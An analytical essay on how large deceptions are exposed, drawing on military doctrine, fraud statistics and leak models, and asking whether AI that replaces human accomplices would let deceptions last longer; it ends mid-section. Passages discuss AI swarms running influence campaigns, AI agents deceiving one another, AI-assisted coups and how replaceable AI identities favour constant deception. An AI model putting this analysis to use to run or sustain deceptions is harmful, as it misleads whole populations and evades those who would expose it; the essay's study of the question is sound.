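# Why large deceptions have come apart, and whether AI would let them last

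## What a large deception consists of and how it fails

A large deception is a planned effort to make many people believe something false, sustained over time through more than one message or source. States have mounted many. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies fed German commanders false evidence that the invasion would come near Calais. In 1962 the Soviet government denied that it was sending strategic missiles to Cuba while its ships carried them there below deck. In the summer of 1968 it announced military exercises in Eastern Europe as cover for troops about to invade Czechoslovakia.

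Large deceptions have mostly come to light because a participant talked, the deceiver's messages contradicted one another, or people ran into facts that did not fit. Human limits were a large part of the reason, since helpers have consciences and let secrets slip, and writers forget what they wrote earlier. An AI that writes the messages and does the helpers' work might not share those limits. How much longer a deception could last depends on which parts of it the AI takes over.

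### The parts, in an invented town

In a hypothetical town of 10,000 people, a single organisation runs the phones and the internet. It falsely tells residents that contamination has forced the authorities to evacuate the next town, 20 km down the road. Nobody there has left, and the shops are open.

The organisation is the deceiver, the contamination story is the false account, and the residents are the targets. Military planners have the most developed vocabulary for describing deception. The U.S. Army's field manual on the subject, *FM 3-13.4* (2019), treats belief as only a means of getting the target to do something or refrain from doing it. In the town, the aim might be to keep everyone off the road. A resident who believes the story but drives over anyway, because of an emergency for example, does as much damage to the deception as a sceptic who makes the same trip.

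Someone has to produce the account and keep it going. An accomplice does part of this work and knows, or could work out, that the account is false, such as the engineer who reroutes calls to the next town or the clerk who writes the daily bulletin. An unwitting participant works in good faith, like a doctor who hands out masks because the bulletin recommends them. Machines can also do some of the work. The Army wants as few people informed as the work allows, but also one central plan so that all participants present the same story. These aims conflict because a participant who knows very little cannot tell when he is contradicting the plan.

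A channel is any route by which the targets learn about the world, including their own eyes. The phones and the internet are controlled channels because the deceiver decides what they carry. Uncontrolled channels include the road, gossip over a fence and the glow of the next town's street lamps. In a dilemma the Army names after R. V. Jones, a British scientist who worked in wartime intelligence, deception gets harder as the target gains channels that could confirm the real situation, but more convincing with each channel the deceiver manipulates. If the organisation cuts the phones altogether, the targets can't use them to learn the truth, but the organisation can't use them to support the deception either.

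The street lamps are what the Army calls a "competing observable", something the target can detect that contradicts the story. Planners can hide it, shut the channel that would reveal it, or accept the risk. The organisation might instead explain the lamps by saying that clean-up crews work at night, but then it would also have to account for where the crews come from and where they buy their food. The Army advises planners to use as little falsehood as they can because each false item is one more thing the facts can contradict.

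The Joint Staff's *JP 3-13.4*, the doctrine that the American services share, requires a story to be believable, verifiable, consistent with what the target already knows, and within the deceiver's apparent ability to carry out. The story must be verifiable because a doubter will check it and should find support. If the story involves an evacuation, for example, a call to the next town's bakery should reach a recording about it.

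The remaining part is feedback, meaning what the deceiver learns about how the targets are reacting. The Joint Staff's ideal is a closed loop, in which the channels that carry the account out also bring back news of its reception. The National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) describes an older version, attributed to the CIA officer James Angleton, in which an outside person supplies the victim with false information and an inside person, usually a mole, reports how the victim took it. The deceiver can then fit the next message to what the victim wants to believe. In the Second World War, the Allies got their feedback from codebreaking, when decrypted messages showed them that German troops were staying in Norway, as the deception intended. In the town, whoever runs the network can read what residents write to one another, but not hear the doubts they voice only at the kitchen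 table.

### Hiding, lying and forging

If the organisation had only blocked all news from the next town, the residents would be ignorant about it rather than mistaken. Philosophers disagree about whether that is deception. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, James Edwin Mahon starts from the traditional definition, on which to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan (1977) would also count preventing someone from acquiring a true belief, as when a man hides part of the newspaper so that his wife will not read about an earthquake abroad. Mahon replies that she is ignorant rather than mistaken. In *Secrets vs. Lies*, he also arranges such acts by how much information people share, from candour through reticence and secrecy down to deception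 and lying, and on that scale keeping a secret involves no deception.

Mahon's distinction between secrets and falsehoods is the useful one for understanding how deceptions fail. A secret fails when the hidden fact gets out. A falsehood can fail that way too, but it can also contradict another falsehood or something a passer-by sees.

Deceivers nevertheless seldom manage with secrecy alone. Barton Whaley, who studied surprise attacks, held that every deception combines hiding the real with showing the false. He looked at 61 battles between 1914 and 1968 in which the attacker achieved strategic surprise, and could credit the attacker's security measures in only four. Deception was the main cause or a significant factor in 82% of the strategic surprises. (The figures come from the editor's introduction to Davis and Grabo's *Deception*, a 1972 talk to military planners by two American analysts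 whose job was to warn of attacks.)

Some philosophers widen the traditional definition of deception to include making someone persist in a false belief, which is usually easier than creating a new one. The Army lists this as a maxim. Hitler and his senior advisers already expected the Allies to land near Calais, so the Allies only had to encourage that belief. Residents who have always distrusted a chemical plant in the next town will likewise need little persuading to believe a false accusation against it.

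A falsehood may also concern where a message comes from. Mahon's examples include a speaker who makes a true statement in a faked accent, and someone who wears a police uniform without being a police officer. A forged source is a document, person, outlet or institution that the deceiver presents as someone or something it is not. When the organisation warns of contamination under its own name, it lies about content. When a resident receives a text that appears to come from her cousin in the next town but that the cousin never wrote, the text is a forgery, even if everything it says is true. Somebody has to inspect the next town to refute the warning, but can expose the text by finding the cousin and asking.

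### Four stages of failure

Failure usually starts with private suspicion, when a target doubts the account but has no proof or keeps quiet. Discovery comes when at least one person outside the plot has evidence that the account is false. Exposure comes when evidence becomes available to the people the deceiver misled. Collapse of belief comes when most of them stop believing the account. The process can stop at any of these stages, and it can also skip stages. For example, an accomplice who confesses in public exposes a deception that nobody had suspected.

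Suspicions of deception often fail to reach the top of an organisation. Davis and Grabo warned the planners that an analyst who sees through an enemy's deception will quite likely be in the minority, and that a minority view is unlikely to get through the many layers between the analyst and the top. The town has no such layers, but a resident with doubts does not know who else has them.

The Americans discovered the Soviet missiles in Cuba without the help of a traitor. Davis and Grabo call the Soviet operation a masterpiece of security, with not one specific leak about the plans or the cargoes. President Kennedy learned of the missiles on 16 October 1962 and told the public on 22 October, so the deception continued to work on ordinary Americans for six days after it had failed against their government.

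People can also go on believing a deception after it has been exposed. The Soviet Union had announced exercises for years before 1968 and had always held some exercise, so many American analysts reported the ones announced that year more or less at face value. Davis and Grabo recall that even after the troops invaded Czechoslovakia, some reviews by professionals still described the exercises as if they had happened, including scenarios that came entirely from the Soviet press.

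### How the town might find out

Suppose the engineer who reroutes the calls tells her sister about the deception. The engineer is credible because she did the work and knew its purpose from the start, and her sister can repeat the story in person, where the deceiver cannot delete it. Someone who took part unknowingly can do similar damage to the deception once he starts to wonder, for instance, why nobody asked his bus company for a single bus to evacuate a whole town.

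A contradiction is weaker evidence. One resident gets a text in her cousin's name from a reception centre to the north, and an uncle gets one in the same name from a centre to the south. They notice the conflict only if they compare messages, and even then they learn only that at least one is wrong. It may have been a mix-up, and the next town could still be empty. Unless such contradictions accumulate, most probably lead only to private suspicion.

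Anyone who walks there, which takes about four hours, can find out whether the story is true. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a paper on how AI agents persuade and deceive one another, names two skills that deception needs and persuasion does not: keeping a false narrative consistent, and identifying what the target cannot independently verify. The organisation's story is only partly safe from checking, because contamination can be invisible but anyone can see whether a town is empty. The story does offer some protection against exposure, since it gives people a reason not to go and, if a neighbour goes anyway, a reason to keep away from her when she comes home. The other 9,999 may therefore never learn what one walker discovered. The reports of a dozen walkers would be harder to dismiss, and every further day brings some chance of another walker. Statisticians call the daily chance of exposure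 a hazard rate.

### The strong claim about AI

The strong form of the claim is that a deceiver with capable AI needs no human accomplices, can send every target personal messages that never contradict one another, and can continue for years without tiring. As of late 2026, AI agents carry out long tasks alone or in large teams, and they write fluent messages tailored to each reader at little cost. *IO Factory* (2026), a study that simulates AI-run influence campaigns, describes "swarms" of agents that keep stable identities and pursue a shared goal.

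If deceivers could use AI instead of accomplices, fewer people would help produce the false account, so fewer could reveal it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report on AI that companies use internally before release, makes a similar argument about coups. It says that a small group with highly advanced AI systems could orchestrate a coup, which traditionally requires many human conspirators. This scenario is hypothetical, and it still involves a company executive and a few trusted researchers, any of whom might talk.

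Consistent personal messages would change the account itself and what the controlled channels carry. For comparison, in 2016 staff of Russia's Internet Research Agency posed as Americans on Twitter. One percent of users saw 70% of the agency's content, and researchers found no measurable effect on opinions or turnout. In *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) blame the agency's limited reach on human labour, blunt messaging and slow iteration, and argue that large language models remove all three. They may be right about reach, but a message that reaches more people will not necessarily change more minds.

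*IO Factory* reports that human operators were expensive and slow, and could not easily pass as many different ordinary people over long periods. Software doesn't tire, so it can keep a deception going for longer, read every reply at any hour, and quickly adjust the next message. But Schroeder and colleagues note that such systems cannot improve without measurable feedback, and private conversations at home don't provide any.

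Better messages may persuade more residents to stay off the road, but they do not close it, empty the next town or put out the town's lamps. To close the road, the deceiver needs somebody, or something, to guard it, and a person guarding it at night can see the lamps too. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which deals with Africa, predicts that campaigns will mix humans and AI rather than be fully autonomous, because effective operations still depend on local networks. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that some people are harder to persuade than others, so an AI that tries to recruit someone risks leaking part of its plan.

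## How long deceptions last and how long they need to

Historians can study only the deceptions they know about, so most of their cases are ones that somebody exposed. This selection bias makes deceptions look more fragile than they are.

The effect can be large. Suppose that 100 deceptions start in the same year. Fifty are flimsy, with a 50% chance of exposure each year, and fifty are sturdy, with a 2% chance. After ten years, practically all the flimsy ones have been exposed, but only nine of the sturdy ones have, and the other 41 are still running. A historian who collects the 59 known cases will find that two thirds were exposed within two years, and may conclude that deceptions rarely last.

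Wars are a partial exception, because a government that has won, unlike a company that has cheated its shareholders, may be happy to reveal how it deceived people. The British and American governments began to open their files on Second World War deceptions soon after Whaley finished *Stratagem* (1969), a count of surprise attacks that he compiled without classified material.

### The collapse of an auditor

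To estimate how many deceptions stay hidden, researchers need an event that exposes them regardless of how well they were hidden. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of Arthur Andersen, a firm that audited about a fifth of large American listed companies in 2001. That autumn, a scandal over the accounts of one of its clients, the energy company Enron, put all its other clients under suspicion. They had to hire new auditors, who had strong reason to examine the old accounts closely. Journalists and short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls, also looked for similar frauds.

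The estimate rests on a simple piece of probability. The share of companies that get caught equals the share that cheat multiplied by the chance of catching a cheat. Dyck and colleagues assume that Andersen's clients had cheated as often as other companies, so that any difference in the share caught must come from the chance of catching them. They also assume that the scrutiny of Andersen's former clients exposed every fraud there was. It follows that:

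chance of detection in normal times = share of other companies caught ÷ share of former Andersen clients caught

If investigators caught 1% of other companies and 3% of Andersen's former clients, for example, then normal scrutiny would catch one fraud in three.

The sample held 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. Dyck and colleagues counted only frauds that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Nobody saw Andersen's collapse coming, so fear of the extra scrutiny could not have kept anyone from starting those frauds. The answer depended on what counted as fraud:

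| Measure | Cases | Estimated share detected |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors exposed | 21 | 0.29 |
| Corrected accounts, leaving out clerical errors | 168 | 0.34 |
| Securities fraud lawsuits of all kinds | 63 | 0.47 |
| Enforcement releases by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 59 | 0.52 |

All four figures are upper bounds, because the true chance of detection is lower if some of the former Andersen clients kept their frauds hidden even then. Dyck and colleagues think this is most likely for the lawsuits and the SEC releases. A new auditor has no particular reason to discover that a client has been fixing prices, and the SEC had little to gain from cases that involved a defunct auditor. Their best estimate therefore uses only the corrected accounts and the frauds that auditors exposed, and it is 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45). By the same reasoning,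 about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

A court convicted Andersen of obstructing justice, although the Supreme Court later unanimously overturned the verdict. Dyck and colleagues checked whether Andersen's clients were more dishonest than other companies. They compared the two groups on eight measures for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that Andersen's clients cheated more. They also repeated the test for 2004 to 2006, when the special scrutiny had faded. If Andersen's clients were more prone to fraud, they should still have been caught more often. For SEC releases and corrected accounts, the rates were almost the same in both groups. For lawsuits, the ratio was 0.63, which is statistically compatible with no difference but, with only 53 cases, isn't strong evidence that there was none.

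Dyck and colleagues take the later years as a sign that the extra scrutiny exposed frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden, rather than just finding them sooner. But they use "fraud" loosely. The companies settled the lawsuits out of court, so nobody proved intent, and a company can correct its accounts without having lied. The one-in-three figure also comes from companies that must all pay outside auditors, so it may not apply where there is no auditor, as in the town whose residents hear that their neighbours have fled.

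### How long frauds run and who reports them

The Andersen study gives no durations. The largest collection of them comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body whose members investigate theft, bribery and false accounting inside organisations. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) draws on members' accounts of 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, which they investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The median fraud lasted 12 months before detection. A third were detected within six months, and 5% ran for more than five years. False financial statements, which most resemble large deceptions because they mislead outsiders as well as colleagues, lasted a median of 24 months. Frauds by ordinary employees lasted a median of 8 months, compared with 23 months for those by owners and executives.

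Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audits, the next most common method. About 55% of the tips came from employees, 21% from customers and 11% from vendors. Confessions exposed only 1% or 2% of the frauds. ACFE does not separate employees who took part in a fraud from those who only noticed something odd, but since confessions are so rare, many of the tipsters were probably bystanders, who could still report a fraud if AI replaced the human accomplices.

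The fraud data give little support to the idea that a deception with fewer people in it lasts longer. The median fraud lasted 12 months whether one person committed it, or two, or three or more. The physicist David Grimes assumes in his model of conspiracies that each extra participant adds to the risk of a leak. If so, frauds by larger groups should have come to light sooner. Perhaps larger groups offset that risk in other ways, since two colleagues who collude can approve each other's invoices.

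The ACFE figures also cover only frauds that somebody detected, and ACFE acknowledges that its cases do not represent all occupational fraud. The typical undetected fraud might have stopped after three months or might still be running after twenty years, and the 12-month median does not show which. Likewise, tips account for 43% of successful detections, but that does not mean tips would expose 43% of hidden frauds.

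### How people discover everyday lies

Research suggests that private lies are exposed in fairly similar ways to large deceptions. In 2002 Park, Levine and colleagues asked students to recall a lie they had detected and explain how they detected it. According to Sánchez and Masip's summary in *Do people detect deception the way they think they do?* (2020), people usually found out long after hearing the lie, and from something other than the liar's behaviour. Somebody else told them, physical evidence turned up, the liar confessed, or the story clashed with what they already knew. In laboratory experiments, by contrast, people usually have only a stranger's words and manner to go on, and they judge correctly about 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

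Later studies confirmed the pattern, but Sánchez and Masip's own study of 70 students gave a less clear result. They asked the students first how lies can be detected, and then how they had detected lies themselves. Among the 26 who described one particular lie, the share mentioning evidence, other people's reports or similar information rose from 19% on the first question to 73% on the second. Yet 81% still mentioned the liar's behaviour, which remained the most common answer in the study as a whole. A nervous face may have prompted some students to look for evidence, or they may have remembered it as more telling than it was. This study has the same selection bias, since the students could only describe lies they had noticed.

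An AI that communicates in text has no facial expressions that could reveal a lie. If expressions reveal few lies anyway, this gives the AI only a small advantage over a human liar.

### What removing one risk does

A deception can be at risk of exposure in several ways at once, and how much the deceiver gains by blocking one depends on how likely the others are to expose it. Statisticians call these competing risks and analyze causes of death the same way.

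Suppose that each day in the invented town brings a 3% risk that an accomplice talks, a 1% risk that residents compare messages and find contradictions, and a 6% risk that somebody walks to the next town and comes back with a convincing report. If these risks are independent, they add up to a hazard rate of 10% a day. If that rate stays constant, the expected life of the deception is one divided by the rate, or 10 days. If an AI replaces the accomplices and writes messages that never conflict, the hazard rate falls to 6% a day and the expected life rises to about 17 days. Further improvements in the AI's writing can't extend it, because the remaining risk comes entirely from people who walk to the next town.

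If the total hazard rate is h and the deceiver removes a share s of it, the deception's expected life grows from 1/h to 1/(h(1 − s)), a factor of 1/(1 − s). As long as the hazards are constant and independent, each cause's share of the exposures equals its share of the total hazard, so the fraud examiners' percentages can be used as s. For employees' tips, for example, s is 55% of 43%, or about 24%.

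| Risk removed | Share of the total | Expected life grows by a factor of | A 12-month median becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' tips | 24% | 1.3 | 16 months |
| All tips | 43% | 1.75 | 21 months |
| Half of all risk | 50% | 2 | 2 years |
| Nine tenths of all risk | 90% | 10 | 10 years |

Removing the first half of the risk that a deception will collapse only doubles its expected life, and going from 90% of the risk removed to 95% also doubles it. A deceiver who wants a tenfold gain has to remove nearly all of the risk, including whatever is hardest to control.

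These figures are an illustration, not a forecast. The assumption of a constant hazard fits reasonably well, at least for detected frauds. With a 12-month median, a constant hazard would mean that 29% of frauds are detected within six months and 75% within two years, with 3% still running after five. The fraud examiners' figures are 33%, 78% and 5%. Slightly more frauds end early, and slightly more last past five years, than a constant hazard predicts, as would happen if some frauds were easier to detect than others.

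Independence is harder to defend. A tip may send the auditors in, and an accomplice may decide to talk because the story is already in doubt. Removing accomplices could then make contradictions less dangerous too, and the deceiver would gain more than the formula implies. The gain could also be smaller, because someone who can no longer phone in a tip might take the evidence to a journalist instead. In ACFE's data, the median fraud lasted 11 months in organisations with a hotline or another formal way to report fraud, and 17 months in those without. That is about one and a half times as long, roughly the size of effect in the table, although organisations without hotlines probably also have weaker controls in general.

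Frauds can also end undetected, as when the fraudster pays the money back or retires. Suppose, loosely following Dyck and colleagues, that only a third of frauds end in detection. Tips, which account for 43% of detections, then end about 14% of all frauds, and removing them lengthens the average fraud by only 17%. But the share of frauds that are ever detected falls from 33% to 22%. For a deceiver who can choose when to stop, fewer leaks therefore mainly improve the chance of never being caught.

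The inference from companies to whole populations is the weakest. An employee who suspects fraud can go to a supervisor, the police or a newspaper, but a resident of a town where the deceiver runs the phones would have to find somebody to tell and a way to reach them.

### Deceptions with a deadline

Whether an extra nine months matters depends on how long the deception needs to last. A deception with the same hazard as the median fraud has about a 98.7% chance of surviving a week, and removing all tips raises that only to 99.2%. Its chance of surviving ten years is about one in a thousand. Removing all tips raises that to one in fifty, so it would still almost certainly fail. It would have an even chance of lasting ten years only if nine tenths of the risk were removed. AI that removes some of the risk would therefore do little for short deceptions, which mostly work anyway, and would not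 be enough for very long ones.

Military deceivers usually work to a deadline. Operation Fortitude, the Allied effort to keep German forces near Calais, had to last only until the troops in Normandy were securely ashore. Whaley recorded separately whether the attacker in each operation in his collection tried to deceive the victim and whether the attacker achieved surprise. Attackers achieved surprise in 74 of the 84 operations with deception (88%) and in 30 of the 83 without it (36%). In an enlarged version of the collection, with 232 engagements up to 1973, they achieved surprise in about 93% of the engagements with deception and about a third of those without.

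The way Whaley gathered his cases affects both percentages. He tried to list every strategic operation that involved surprise or deception, but the 53 operations with neither are only examples. Since ordinary attacks far outnumber surprise attacks, a full list would put the rate of surprise without deception well below a third. The 88% rate with deception is probably too high. In his introduction to the 2007 reprint, Whaley explains that about halfway through the research he made it a rule to look closely for deception whenever a source reported surprise. Only six of his cases had reached him already labelled as deceptions, so a ruse that failed to surprise anyone was less likely to get into the collection.

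Still, Whaley's case histories show why a deadline helps so much. In every one, the attackers' secrets leaked and the victim had some more or less specific warning. The attackers only had to keep the victim from settling on the right reading of the evidence until the attack began, after which exposure no longer mattered. The victim did not even have to believe the false story. Whaley recommends giving the enemy at least two wrong possibilities alongside the real one, because a commander who ignores the main false one but cannot choose between the others may still guess wrong or spread his forces too thin.

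A crude deception can long outlast its usefulness if it confirms what the victim already fears. In the autumn of 1940 Hitler gave up his plan to invade Britain but kept pretending he would invade. Whaley calls the campaign flimsy, but the British, who were the best deceivers of the war, kept taking the threat seriously for more than a year.

### When to spend a deception

Some deceptions depend on trust that took years to build and that one lie may destroy. Whaley notes that the BBC would risk only a very occasional false item in its news broadcasts, because more would have ruined the credibility that made a false item worth planting. Similarly, a double agent gains more of the enemy's trust with each true report, and may lose it with his first big lie.

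Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, turned this into a decision problem. A government holds some resource for achieving surprise, such as a double agent, a broken code or a secret weapon. Using it risks revealing it. The government knows what is at stake today and roughly how often larger stakes arise, but not when they will next arise. Axelrod proved that the best policy in his model is to keep the resource in reserve until the stakes reach a certain threshold, and then use it.

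He illustrates the rule with a die that sets the stakes. His figures fit a game in which the player loses the number rolled, in dollars, on each turn spent waiting and wins double the number on the turn the resource is used. A player who uses the resource on the first roll wins $7 on average. Waiting for a three or higher raises the average to $8.25, the best possible, while holding out for a six leads to an average loss of $3. Some waiting helps, but a player who insists on the perfect occasion loses more along the way than that occasion brings in.

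A deceiver who waits also runs the risk that the enemy will discover the resource before he has used it. Axelrod and Iliev, in *The Timing of Cyber Conflict*, extend the model to cover this, with hidden flaws in computer systems as their main example. They describe a resource by two probabilities. Persistence, P, is the chance that it will still work in the next period if its owner leaves it alone, and stealth, S, is the chance that it will still work if he uses it. The value of the resource is then:

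V = pG / [(1 − wP) + pw(P − S)]

Here p is the chance that the stakes reach the owner's threshold, G is the average gain when they do, and w is a discount on future gains. The best threshold maximizes V.

Suppose a die again sets the stakes, w is 0.9 and persistence is 0.8. The owner of a resource with a stealth of only 0.1 should wait for a three or higher. If stealth rises to 0.8, he should use the resource at every opportunity, because using it makes it no less likely to survive. He should also act sooner when persistence is low, because an unused resource will soon be worthless anyway. He should wait longer when the stakes are occasionally enormous. If the six faces of the die stand for stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the owner of the resource with a stealth of 0.1 does best to wait for one of the top two.

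Axelrod and Iliev apply this to Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. It also deceived the operators by keeping the control panel from showing that the machines were changing speed. The worm's persistence was low because it relied on four previously unknown software flaws, any of which somebody might have found and repaired. Its designers had worked hard on stealth, and the stakes were high because delaying a nuclear programme is worth most before the country has enough material for a bomb. All three considerations favoured immediate use. The worm went undetected for 17 months and set the Iranian programme back by perhaps six months.

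The same equation suggests one way AI could change the timing of deceptions. If AI lets a deceiver replace an exposed false identity overnight with another just as good, it matters little whether he used the old one or left it idle. P and S are then equal, the last term disappears, and the best policy is to deceive on every occasion, however trivial. Identities this easy to replace would probably lead to many more small deceptions. A double agent whom the enemy has trusted for years is harder to replace, so the old reasons for patience still apply to him.

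This kind of patience makes a clean record hard for potential targets to interpret. Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders not to judge their vulnerability by what they see when the stakes are low or moderate, because an attacker may be saving his best resources for a crisis. A source that has been truthful for ten quiet years may be honest, or whoever controls it may be waiting until the stakes are high enough to justify a deception.

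## Leaks from the people who take part

A deceiver who waits years for the right moment has to keep his helpers quiet all that time. Some helpers talk because their conscience troubles them, and others because the deceiver sacked them or owes them money. A few defect and offer what they know in exchange for protection. Many leaks are due to carelessness. Even a helper who never talks leaves notes, invoices and chat messages that somebody can capture or steal.

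### Two Russian agencies

The Internet Research Agency in St Petersburg, whose staff posed as Americans on Twitter in 2016, reportedly employed hundreds of people to flood websites with comments praising the Kremlin. An operation that size has to hire strangers, and early in 2015 it hired Lyudmila Savchuk, a journalist who says she took the job to expose it. She worked there for about two months. According to Euronews' *Bringing the trolls out of the dark* (2015), the agency sacked her after she published stories under a pseudonym. She then sued over unpaid wages and the lack of a proper contract, which forced the secretive company to answer to a court.

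In August the court awarded her the one rouble she had asked for, but refused to close the agency. She was happy anyway, and told reporters that her main goal had been to prove that the trolls exist, according to DW's *Former Kremlin 'troll' wins case against ex-employer* (2015). Global Voices' *Russian 'Troll Factory' Agrees to Compensate Former Employee* (2015) notes that reporters had often relied on other current and former employees of such places.

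In NPR's *Meet the activist who uncovered the Russian troll factory* (2018), Savchuk recalls that trolls and state-controlled media called her a CIA operative and a pervert. The agency kept operating, and a Russian labour case did little to help American Twitter users recognise its accounts a year later. It was 2018 before American prosecutors indicted 13 people from the agency, including several Savchuk had worked with.

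Leaked files exposed secrets of the Social Design Agency, a Russian public relations firm that works for the Kremlin. The firm took part in the Doppelgänger campaign, which spread false stories on copies of real news sites. In April 2024 *The Washington Post* reported on documents that a Western intelligence service had given it. They included the firm's proposals for spreading its content. One was to use short-lived social media accounts that would be hard to trace, according to CORRECTIV's *Inside Doppelganger* (2024). A much larger leak followed in September. Hackers had taken 2.4 gigabytes of internal data between 2022 and 2024, according to Euromaidan Press' *From Putin's office to your timeline* (2024).

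*Leaked Files from Putin's Troll Factory* (Laine and Morozova, 2024) describes a leaked "Register of Fakes and Doppelgangers" that listed 73 pieces of disinformation. One project aimed at Germany and France had quotas of 60 cartoons, 180 memes and 400 comments. Commenters were instructed to give the opinions of a 38-year-old German, American or Polish woman.

The firm wrote such things down because it had a client to satisfy. It tallied 33.9 million comments for the first four months of 2024 and listed the poll ratings of far-right parties as measures of success. Its head, Ilya Gambashidze, also took notes on at least 20 meetings of the Russian presidential administration in a single year, according to an FBI affidavit. People who work on the same false account need records to coordinate, and those records can be stolen.

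After the leak Sofia Zakharova, an official in the presidential administration, demanded to know why anyone had taken notes on closed-door meetings. In June 2025 a colleague updated her on new precautions. Staff were to disconnect the webcams and microphones on office laptops, and the colleague was apparently monitoring how often Gambashidze came to the office. These details are public because of another leak, again apparently by hackers. *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026) drew on several dozen of the leaked files. RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* reports that they came from a chat platform the firm shared with the Kremlin. Chat participants used pseudonyms such as "Bruce Lee" and "Immanuel Kant", but the files included a spreadsheet that matched pseudonyms to real people.

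One of the leaked plans, apparently never carried out, was to desecrate a monument to Charles de Gaulle in Paris in the name of Ukrainian nationalists. The planners thought the police would probably arrest whoever did it, so they wanted people who had taken no part in earlier attacks and who were certain they were working for a Ukrainian charity. This is compartmentalisation, telling each participant only what the task requires, with a lie added. If the police had caught them, even an honest confession would have supported the false account.

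The firm was still running operations in several countries in 2025, despite the leak the year before. These included a fake news video claiming that Ukraine's president had bought his mother a flat in Dubai. In its own report, the firm estimated the video's potential reach at 86 million views.

### How likely is it that somebody talks?

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used a model to test conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. The model estimates how soon a participant would have given the secret away if the theory were true. Ross (2022), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, calls this kind of reasoning the "argument from loose lips".

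Let p be the chance that one participant leaks the secret in a given year, on purpose or by accident. The chance that he keeps it is 1 − p. If there are N participants and each acts independently, the chance that all of them keep it for the year is (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Grimes then uses φ as a hazard rate, the average number of leaks per year, and treats leaks as a Poisson process, the standard model for rare events that happen at random moments. In such a process the chance of no event in t years is e^(−φt). The chance that the secret has leaked by then is:

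L = 1 − e^(−φt)

He assumes that any one leak is enough to expose the conspiracy, and leaves out discovery by outsiders.

This works if the number of participants stays the same. Grimes also wanted to cover secrets about a single event, where φ falls as the participants die. But he mistakenly multiplied the current, lower φ by the whole time elapsed, as if it had been that low from the start. In one of his examples, 5,000 people share a secret and their number halves every ten years. The calculated chance that the secret had already come out peaked at 12% after 14 years and then fell, which is impossible because a secret that has come out stays out. Three days after publication, a reader, nmrqip, pointed out the error in a comment, *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (2016).

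Grimes agreed. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaces φt with the hazard accumulated year by year:

L = 1 − exp(−∫ φ(s) ds), with the integral running from 0 to t

The chance of exposure can now only rise. In the example, it reaches 20% after 14 years and levels off at about 30%, when hardly anyone is left to talk. The error did not affect Grimes's conclusions, because he drew them from cases with a constant number of participants.

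He still needed a value for p, and took it from three scandals. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor, exposed PRISM, the National Security Agency's surveillance of internet users. In 1972 Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service observed Black men with syphilis without telling them what they had or, once penicillin was available, treating them with it. And in 1998 Frederic Whitehurst exposed unsound forensic work at the FBI's laboratory. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. Setting L to one half and solving for p gives a lower bound:

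p = 1 − (1 − (ln 2)/t)^(1/N)

| Case | People (N) | Years (t) | Leaks per person per year (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 × 10⁻⁶ |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ |

Grimes used the lowest rate, about four leaks per million people per year, so that his assumptions would favor the conspirators. If all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak had known of a hoax, the chance of exposure would have passed 95% after 3.68 years. For the risk to stay below 5%, a conspiracy can involve at most 1,257 people for ten years, or 125 for a century.

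### A ceiling of one leak a year

The correction leaves another oddity in the formula. Since φ is a probability, it cannot exceed 1, but Grimes uses it as a number of leaks per year. The predicted rate therefore stays below one leak a year however many people take part, and a 95% chance of exposure always takes at least three years. This is why his results for the largest conspiracies are so close together. A conspiracy to hide a cure for cancer, with 714,000 people involved, would last 3.17 years, only slightly less than the moon hoax.

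The ceiling also depends on the unit of time. A later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021), uses a rate per week, so the ceiling becomes one leak a week. A plot among 2.1 million telecoms employees then has a 95% chance of exposure within 20 weeks. Under the yearly version of the formula, the same plot would take three years to reach that chance.

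A simpler form avoids the problem. If each of N people leaks at a rate of p per year, the rates add up to pN, and:

L = 1 − exp(−pNt)

This version gives the same answer whether one counts time in weeks or years. It also agrees closely with Grimes's version when pN is well below 1. For the moon hoax pN is larger than that, and the time to a 95% chance of exposure falls from 3.68 years in Grimes's version to 1.8 years in this one.

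The average wait for the first leak is 1/(pN), so a deceiver who cuts the number of people who know by a factor of a thousand can expect the secret to last a thousand times longer:

| People who know | Leak rate (p) | Average time to a leak | Chance of a leak within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ | 49 years | 18% |
| 5 | 4.09 × 10⁻⁶ | 49,000 years | 0.02% |
| 5,000 | 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.8 years | over 99.9% |
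| 5 | 2.45 × 10⁻⁴ | 800 years | 1.2% |

Nobody should plan on 49,000 years. The two leak rates differ by a factor of 60, and both are shakier than their decimals suggest.

### Doubts about the leak rates

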